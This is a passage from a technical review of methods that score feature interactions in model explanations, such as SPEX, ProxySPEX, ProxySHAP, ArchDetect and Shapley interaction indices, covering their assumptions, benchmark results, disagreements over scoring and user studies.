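Interactions improve the prediction in every row, but the improvement shrinks as inputs get longer and is small on long DROP paragraphs. Where an exhaustive index can run, it is about as good as SPEX, and slightly better for HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 63 sentences. SPEX is therefore mainly useful for longer inputs. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. An input of that length has 341,376 groups of three sentences, and none of the other third-order methods could run on it.

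### A closed model and a false trolley problem

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to the closed model GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The right answer is true, but the model answered false 92.1% of the time. The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

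In the SHAP scores, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". A text of about 50 words has some 230,000 groups of four, so trying groups at random would be very unlikely to find this one. This combination of words is typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. They did not test this explanation further, for example by rewording those four words and asking the model again.

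They did run such a test with the small Llama model, which was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader has not yet stretched. This was surprising, because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%, so the scores had identified a real influence, though clearly not the main cause of the error.

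### Letting decision trees do the search

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words interact strongly, pairs and single words within the group usually also have large coefficients. A search can then build large groups from smaller ones.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the previous ones. Each tree splits greedily on whichever feature reduces the error most at that point. It can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ because splitting on feature 1 reduces the error immediately, after which splitting on feature 2 becomes useful, and then feature 3.

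The trees then serve as a proxy for the model, and their Fourier coefficients are easy to calculate from the leaves up. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients for groups without the splitting feature, and half the difference gives those for groups with it. If a tree predicts 2 when a word is masked and 6 when it is kept, F(∅) is 4 and the word's coefficient is −2. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and re-estimates them from the original outputs if this improves the fit. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

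The tests used between 6,900 and 27,700 masks for an input of 400 words. ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model, and on film reviews and image captions it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. It was only about three times faster than SPEX with DistilBERT and five times faster with a larger vision-language model, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should approach tenfold as each model call takes longer.

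The same approach works when the features are training examples rather than parts of an input. Butler and colleagues treated an image classifier's 50,000 training images as features, so masking an image meant training the classifier without it. Other researchers had already trained 300,000 such classifiers, each on a random half of the images. ProxySPEX used these results to find pairs of near-duplicate images with overlapping effects among the 1.25 billion possible pairs.

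### Correcting the proxy

ProxySPEX explains the trees, so any difference between the trees and the model causes errors in its scores. ProxySHAP (Thies et al., May 2026) addresses this. Interaction indices are linear, so the model's score equals the trees' score plus the score for the difference between the model and the trees. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' score exactly and can estimate the score for the difference with the SHAP-IQ formula. If the trees fit well, the difference is small, which makes the estimate less noisy.

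ProxySHAP also computes the scores from the trees more efficiently. A tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, so the version of ProxySPEX in shapiq discards the smallest. ProxySHAP instead uses a formula for each leaf's direct contribution to an index, extending earlier exact algorithms for trees. This was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than the Fourier method, except for groups of three in very shallow trees, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster.

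Across 54 data sets, including tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP usually had a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was better for pairs on some data sets with about 30 features when it had enough runs. ProxySHAP also worked on two tables with 1,617 and 1,776 features. At that size, researchers can calculate the true scores only if the explained model is a tree ensemble, which favours a proxy made of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that ProxySHAP's advantage persisted for transformers and graph networks, but the comparisons with true scores for those models used much smaller inputs.

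With 35,000 runs, the correction improved Shapley scores for pairs up to about 90 features, but it made the estimates for groups of three worse when there were more than 30 features. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is far larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For groups of three among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million runs. Users therefore have to rely on the uncorrected trees for long prompts.

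### Do only a few small groups matter?

The assumption that important groups are small can be checked on short inputs, where exhaustive methods can run. Under random masking the Fourier terms are uncorrelated, so each larger group size adds its own share to R². For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, the results of Kang and colleagues support the assumption well, with an R² of 0.84 for single words, 0.96 with pairs added, 0.99 with groups of three and 1.00 with groups of four. For HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, the values are 0.38, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84. Groups of five or more may therefore account for up to 16% of the variance, although some of that is probably estimation error. Questions that require combining facts appear to produce interactions among larger groups than judging a review does.

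It is harder to establish whether the important groups are also few. SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, which is fewer than the number of words in them. For the shortest reviews it used 370, an average of 37% of all possible coefficients, which is hardly sparse even if many of them are tiny. R² also fell from 1.00 for the shortest reviews to 0.71 for the longest. SPEX probably missed a larger share of the interactions in the longest reviews, since it had only about twice as many runs and a model is unlikely to use fewer interactions for 1,500 words than for 12. The result for long reviews is best read as showing that about 80 terms can account for about 70% of the variance, with the source of the other 30% unknown.

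The evidence for hierarchy has a similar weakness. Butler and colleagues measured it on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each group with a large coefficient, they dropped one feature at a time and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also large. The average was consistently above 80%. However, the coefficients came from functions fitted by SPEX, so they omit any interactions SPEX cannot recover. Single features also inflate the average, because dropping the only feature leaves the empty set, which nearly always counts as large. In their illustration, the large sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. The rate is 7/8, even though only one of the two smaller groups within the only pair is large, since {3} is absent. Their stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be large, fell as they included more coefficients, though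 it still favoured hierarchy.

### When the assumption fails

Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail without sparsity. This can happen when too many large coefficients share bins. If 100 coefficients are large, each has a 68% chance of being alone in one of 256 bins, and a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three sets of codes. Decoding the isolated coefficients makes it possible to decode the rest. With 1,000 large coefficients, the chances drop to 2% and 6%, and the decoder has almost nothing to start from. Accuracy is therefore likely to drop abruptly as the number of large coefficients grows. Users can detect the drop by checking R² on new masks.

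ProxySPEX has trouble finding an interaction among a group of features when no smaller subset of the group has an effect. In exclusive-or, for example, neither feature alone changes the output on average, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on either one first and is unlikely to pick one of them from among hundreds of other features. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly in this case, using an artificial function made of ten random groups of five features with no smaller interactions. SPEX does not need hierarchy, so a user who suspects this kind of interaction can run both methods and compare the results.

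Both also limit the size of the groups they can return. For SPEX, the number of features in a group plus the number of wrong signs must not exceed t = 5. A pair survives three wrong signs, but a group of five needs every one of its 55 signs to be right, and a group of six is out of reach however strong it is. Kang and colleagues chose 5 because most of the groups they found were smaller, but a decoder with this limit could not have found larger ones. Raising t to 10 would roughly double the number of calls. (Their decoder also tries alternative readings of the least certain signs, which helps with noise but not with size.)

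Tree methods can give a group a non-zero score only if all its features lie on one path from root to leaf, so the depth of the trees limits the size of the groups they can find. With ProxySHAP's default settings of 100 trees of depth 6, no group of more than six features can have a non-zero score, and at most 128,000 of the 166 million groups of three among 1,000 features can have one. The settings that worked best for very long inputs used 2,000 trees of depth 3, which rules out groups of more than three.

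Random masking makes large groups hard to detect even without these limits. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 only if ten particular words are all present. A random mask keeps all ten once in 1,024 times, so about 42 of SPEX's 43,008 runs would show the effect. The interaction has one Möbius coefficient of size 1, but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of size 1/1,024, which noise would easily hide. A single word that raises the output by 1 contributes about 256 times as much to the variance, so a surrogate could miss the ten-word rule and still have an R² close to 1, even if that rule determined the model's answer to the full prompt.

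## Do methods with more of the properties give better explanations?

In comparative tests, methods with the same properties often score very differently, and Integrated Hessians, which has three of the four properties, has performed as well as methods that have all four. The tests also differ in what counts as a good explanation, so a method can rank first in one and do badly in another.

### Removing interactions from simulated data

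Janizek and colleagues used a version of Remove and Retrain to compare interaction scores. Hooker and colleagues introduced the original benchmark in 2019 for single-feature scores. It replaces a method's highest-ranked features with uninformative values, retrains the model and measures how much its performance drops. A larger drop means the method was better at finding important features.

This does not carry over directly to pairs. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄ with every feature at 1, the only interaction is between features 3 and 4, and it contributes 0.1 to an output of 2.1. Setting features 1 and 2 to zero lowers the output by 2, although they do not interact. Removing features also removes their main effects, so a method could score higher on the test by choosing the wrong pair.

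Janizek and colleagues therefore removed the interaction from the label, the outcome that the network learns to predict, by multiplying the interaction's term by random noise. This requires knowing the label's formula, so they used the simulated data from their comparison of baselines, with ten features and 20 interacting pairs. They tried five functions for combining the two features in a pair: x₁x₂, max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂), tanh(x₁ + x₂) and cos(x₁ + x₂). The network cannot predict a term multiplied by noise, so its squared error in that row rises by about the square of the term. They retrained the network five times at each step.

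Integrated Hessians did better than ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, Contextual Decomposition and the Input Hessian on all five functions. It did about as well as sampled versions of the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. The results are in graphs without exact figures.

The ticks do not predict this order. ArchDetect and the Input Hessian did worse than Integrated Hessians despite having the same three ticks, and so did Contextual Decomposition, which has three ticks and a partial mark. Support for higher-order interactions could not help any method, because every term involves only two features.

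ArchDetect probably loses because it divides each pairwise difference by the features' distances from the baseline. For the term c·x₁x₂ with a baseline of 0, this leaves only c, so the feature values no longer matter. Suppose the label contains 0.05x₁x₂ with both features at 2, and 0.1x₃x₄ with both at 0.5. The terms contribute 0.2 and 0.025, but ArchDetect gives the second pair the higher score. Without the division, ArchDetect would rank the pairs exactly as the Shapley interaction index does with the same baseline, because in a sum of pair functions the pairwise difference does not depend on which other features are present.

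Neural Interaction Detection was at a disadvantage for a different reason. It is global, so Janizek and colleagues had to remove the same feature pairs from every row, while the local methods could choose the largest terms for each row. We can learn little from its worse result about how well it ranks pairs over a whole data set.

The test also removes whole terms, including their main effects, which every function except the product has when the baseline is 0. The term cos(x₁ + x₂) is largest when both features are 0, where a correct interaction score is 0. A perfect interaction score could therefore do worse on this test than a score for the pair's total effect. The products give the clearest test of the five cases, and Integrated Hessians tied with the Shapley indices there as well.

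Integrated Hessians also passed two sanity checks. Janizek and colleagues compared its scores for a trained network with its scores for a network with random weights and for one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 both times, so the scores depend on what the network has learned. Passing these checks is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

### Finding large groups in known functions

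Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions of 40 features, with every feature at 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. Each function also included the plain sum of all the features.

- The first function contains products of pairs.
- The second contains two rules, one for features 1 to 20 and one for features 11 to 30. A rule outputs 1 if all its features have their input values and −1 otherwise.
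- In the third, the first rule instead requires features 1 to 20 to have their baseline values.
- In the fourth, the first rule requires features 1 and 2 to have their input values and feature 3 to have its baseline value.

The table gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Products | Two rules | One rule on baseline values | One mixed rule |
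|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | – | – | – |

A rule that needs 20 features at once shows up in only one of ArchDetect's two contexts. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose functions suited to these contexts and that the rival methods were not designed for them.

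The results for the two Shapley indices are harder to accept. In the second function, two features that share only the first rule have an exact Shapley interaction score of 2/19, and a pair that shares no rule has a score of 0. Both the exact Shapley interaction index and the exact Shapley-Taylor index would therefore rank every true pair above the rest. With 40 features, an exact calculation needs about a trillion model outputs, so the tested versions must have relied on samples. Sampling sets with the index's own weights would include all 18 other features in the rule in one draw out of 19, so a hundred draws per pair would miss the interaction less than 1% of the time. A result of 0.50 suggests that the estimates used very few draws, or used sets that rarely keep most of the features. The test shows that ArchDetect finds such rules with little computation, but it doesn't show that the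 Shapley indices cannot find them.

None of the four functions violates ArchDetect's assumption, which excludes only mixed interactions of more than three features. The mixed rule has exactly three features. A rule that needs two features present and two absent, like the earlier example of warning and reassuring words, would have been a harder test.

Tsang and colleagues looked for support for the assumption in two real models, a BERT sentiment classifier and the image classifier ResNet152. They added random contexts to the two that ArchDetect uses and checked whether the top-ranked pairs changed. The second context changed the ranking a lot, but further ones changed it little. This stability is limited evidence for the assumption, because random contexts rarely contain the exact combination that a large mixed interaction needs, and so could miss such interactions even if they existed.

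Researchers have since tried to make tests with known answers more realistic. Oh tested methods on both true functions and models fitted to them, which lets readers separate the explanation method's errors from the fitted model's. Remove and Retrain uses only fitted models.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) starts from real data instead of a formula. It concerns audits in which language models answer questions about personas with different attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation. Because the true interactions in such answers are unknown, the benchmark uses the answers of three models to build data with real main effects but no interactions, then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. Researchers can then count how many planted interactions a method finds and how many of its findings are false. One scenario also rounds the answers to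 a rating scale, which formula-based tests normally don't do. Since the interactions are planted in the answers and not in the workings of a model, the benchmark tests how well a method detects interactions in data, not how well it explains a single prediction.

### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues also compared scores with human judgements, and the interaction indices did badly. In the sentiment data, people had rated phrases from film reviews on a five-point scale. The phrase column in the table shows the correlation between these ratings and each method's scores. The word column uses the coefficients of a linear model instead of human ratings. For images, the last column shows how well the scores separate regions that belong to the predicted object from other regions, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. ArchAttribute is the part of Archipelago that assigns scores.

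| Method | Score for a group | Words | Phrases | Image regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | Output with only the group kept, minus baseline output | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | Average change when the phrase is masked | 0.768 | 0.794 | – |
| Sampling and Contextual Decomposition | The phrase's part of the network's signal | 0.709 | 0.742 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Sum of single-feature scores | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
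| Difference | Full output, minus output with the group masked | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | Departure from additivity | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | Departure from additivity | – | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | Departure from additivity | 0.168 | −0.018 | 0.530 |

In the phrase column, every method that scores a group's total contribution is above 0.6, and every method that scores its departure from additivity is below 0.3. The number of properties a method has does not explain this difference. The two Shapley indices have all four properties, but Integrated Gradients, which does not detect interactions, matches human judgments far better.

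People rated each phrase on its own, and ArchAttribute also runs the model on the phrase with everything else masked, so its correlation of 0.836 mainly reflects how closely the model's outputs for isolated phrases follow people's ratings. The test counts a positive interaction between "bad" and "awful" as an error, even if that interaction describes the model correctly.

Some details also favour ArchAttribute. The table uses only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, although Tsang and colleagues report similar results for other cut-offs. They also tested some methods only on pairs, because those methods cannot handle groups of arbitrary size.

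In the word column, the Shapley-Taylor figure is 0.754, but it should equal either the Shapley interaction index's 0.168 or ArchAttribute's 0.809. For a single feature, the Shapley interaction index is the ordinary Shapley value, and so is the Shapley-Taylor score if the maximum group size is 1. If the maximum is larger, the Shapley-Taylor score is the output with only that feature kept, minus the baseline output, which is what ArchAttribute measures. Sampling error or a difference in implementation must explain the mismatch, and the same problem may have lowered the Shapley indices' results for phrases and images.

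*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases. It covers two language tasks, two models and three techniques for each type of explanation. Explanations that paired phrases overlapped more with human annotations than those that paired words. This may be because people tend to annotate text in phrases, so the result is evidence about what people find natural, not about what the model used.

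### What should a group's score measure?

The human-label test was part of a disagreement over what an interaction explanation is for. Tsang and colleagues write that "an interaction's importance is not the same as its attribution". They criticise Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index for using non-additivity both to detect a group of features and to score it.

They turn this view into an axiom called Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, each group's score should be the value of its own function. In x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two features should get x₁x₂ and the third should get x₃. A departure from additivity does not generally satisfy this. Their counterexample, without its constant, is

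ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂).

Let features 1 and 3 be 1 in the input and −½ in the baseline. Their function rises from 0 at the baseline to 3 at the input, so Set Attribution gives the pair a score of 3. Keeping one feature at its input value and setting the other to its baseline value gives 1.5, so the pairwise difference is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0. The Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices therefore give the pair a score of 0.

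The example also shows why Janizek and colleagues reject the comparison. Between this baseline and this input, each feature adds 1.5 whether or not the other is present. The group's contribution of 3 is therefore the sum of their separate effects, and 0 is the correct value for their joint effect. Janizek and colleagues used ArchDetect instead of ArchAttribute in their own benchmark, citing their proof that ArchAttribute gives a Group Shapley value.

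The proof assumes that groups do not interact with one another, but in a practical explanation they may. Suppose the model is x₁x₂x₃ with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, and detection finds only the pair of features 1 and 2. ArchAttribute then gives 0 to the pair and 0 to feature 3, although the output rises by 1. The Group Shapley value would give each ½. But the main point of Janizek and colleagues still holds, because ArchAttribute still measures a group's effect on its own, including its main effects.

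Tsang and colleagues also incorrectly state that Integrated Hessians always gives feature 2 in their counterexample a score of 0 because it relies on second derivatives. The diagonal cells of its grid also contain a first derivative. If a feature interacts with no other, its diagonal cell equals its Integrated Gradients score, which for feature 2 is its whole contribution.

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), which is outside the dispute, objects that ArchAttribute's masking keeps only a very small part of the input. A phrase from a film review still makes sense alone, but a few words from a question and its source text may not. The model's output on such a fragment is a poor guide to how it answered the full question.

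Neither side shows that the other's score is wrong. Sarpong and Commey give an even simpler example of this. For x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second if the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct for their baselines. The human-label test supports using total contributions when readers expect a score to match the tone of a phrase, but not the stronger claim that non-additivity is uninterpretable, because it didn't involve people interpreting non-additive scores.

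A method can also report both quantities. iSHAP, by Xu and colleagues, shows a group's separate contributions and its interaction as two numbers. They used it to explain a model's prediction that a 55-year-old patient with diabetes and hypertension would survive Covid-19. The separate contributions of age, diabetes and hypertension added up to 10.2 percentage points, and their interaction contributed another 18.6. Xu and colleagues attribute the interaction to diabetes and hypertension doing less harm at 55 than in the mostly older patients in the data.

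### Faithfulness to image classifiers

Archipelago did best on images when explanations were judged against human labels, but not when they were judged against the model's own behaviour. In the pixel-replacement test by Mehrotra and colleagues, it did worse than Integrated Gradients on all four networks for bird photographs and on one of the four for ImageNet. Archipelago gives every pixel in a region the same score, which hides the fine details that distinguish one bird from another.

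The same test contains a more direct check on whether interactions help. Context-aware first-order and second-order explanations are closely related methods, but only the second-order version uses second derivatives. Both had the same faithfulness to two decimal places on all four networks and both collections, with scores from 0.12 to 0.51, so adding second derivatives made no measurable difference in this test.

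MoXI, which calculates Shapley interactions between image patches, was more competitive, with faithfulness of 0.19 to 0.35 on ImageNet and 0.55 to 0.59 on the birds. H-Sets scored 0.01 to 0.10 higher than MoXI in all eight cases. But larger sets did not make H-Sets more faithful. On one network, its faithfulness was 0.42 with sets of up to 250 pixels and 0.37 with sets of up to 5,000. Using nine sets per image instead of one raised faithfulness by at most 0.06.

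### How additive explanations fail

Explanations that score only single features might get worse as interactions become more common. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested this on 2,000 artificial models with known formulas, varying the number of features, the number of interactions and the size of the interacting groups. The five explanation methods were SHAP, SHAPR (a version of SHAP for dependent features), LIME, MAPLE (which also fits local linear models) and partial dependence.

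A single-feature method doesn't score interactions, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare totals. If the model contains a joint term for features 1 and 2, they add the method's scores for both features and compare the sum with the term's value. When terms overlap, they combine the terms before comparing.

The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the size of the interacting groups. SHAP was the most accurate. On real tabular data, its average error, measured as cosine distance, was between 0.000 and 0.003, compared with 0.062 to 0.962 for the other methods. The models in those tests were additive models or neural networks with an additive structure. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error was 0.049. SHAPR was less accurate than SHAP wherever both could run.

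SHAP's errors probably come from estimating Shapley values with a limited number of model runs, not from the interactions themselves. Exact Shapley values would pass this test perfectly for groups of any size, because the scores of features that interact only with one another always add up to their joint contribution. Estimation error tends to grow with the number of features, which fits the near-zero errors on small tables.

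An explanation can therefore pass the test without revealing the interactions. In the exclusive-or example, Shapley values of 0 and 0 add up to the correct change of 0 and would get a perfect score, although they show nothing of what the model does. A stricter test is whether the scores predict the output on new inputs. The SPEX results on masked text come from such a test, and interactions improved the predictions in every row.

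Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on tabular data. They built new inputs by taking each feature at random from one of two rows. They then added up the scores the chosen values had in the explanations of their original rows, and compared the total with the model's output. On credit data, iSHAP reached an R² of 0.9, while SHAP and LIME reached 0.6 to 0.7. NSHAP gives more detail, scoring every possible group of features, but did no better than SHAP and LIME. Mixing two rows breaks up most large groups, so many of NSHAP's scores describe combinations of values that the new inputs don't contain.

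iSHAP also recovered known groups more accurately than NSHAP on artificial models with up to ten features. The known groups never overlapped, however, and iSHAP always returns groups that do not overlap, so the test suited it.

### Can people use the output?

For the Covid-19 patient, NSHAP took 30 minutes and returned 2,516 scores. Age and hypertension together raised the predicted chance of survival by 7.8 percentage points, but adding race and diabetes to the group gave a score of −9.0. Both scores can be correct because each measures what remains after accounting for smaller groups, but a doctor would find it hard to draw a conclusion from them. iSHAP reduced the explanation to six groups, only two of which contained interactions.

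Xu and colleagues did not test this with people. Their mixing test imitates a study in which participants see explanations and then predict a model's output, but a program adds up the explanation scores in place of the participants. A program can easily add hundreds of scores, so the test measures how much information the scores contain, not whether people can understand them.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) takes a visual approach and tests it with users. The tool starts with a curve of the model's average prediction across one feature, such as predicted bicycle rentals by hour. The user then adds features one at a time. Adding "weekend" limits the curve to weekend rows, and the rush-hour peaks disappear. Adding "winter" limits it further to winter weekends. There is no fixed limit on the number of features, and the user sees only the interactions relevant to one prediction.

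The tool uses real rows similar to the one it explains, at least 50 at a time, so it never creates impossible inputs such as July in winter. But a change in the curve may come from other features that differ in those rows. In data on Titanic passengers, for example, people in first class probably had other advantages besides their cabins. The curves therefore mix the model's interactions with correlations in the data.

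Five machine-learning experts tried the tool and rated it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. All of them could eventually interpret curves with several features. The hardest part was an optional view that separates a new feature's main effect from its interaction with the features already chosen. All five struggled with it, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. Integrated Hessians and the Shapley indices provide this same separation. The result gives some support to Tsang and colleagues' concern about showing non-additivity to users, but the study was small, had no comparison group and tested only one design.

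*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies on other kinds of explanation, describes a trade-off between detailed and simple explanations. It cites evidence that seeing a general overview before the details of single predictions can help people form a more accurate picture of a model.

Letting users control the detail may also help. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for an image classifier, twelve participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. Twelve also felt overwhelmed when they could edit the image, because the edits allowed 64 versions, each with its own explanation. Even so, participants used the edits to clear up confusion about the static explanations, for example by changing the colour of part of a bird and seeing how the scores changed. The experts who tried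 FINCH changed feature values in a similar way, and two of the three who left written comments asked for more ways to do this or for a button explaining the interactions on screen.
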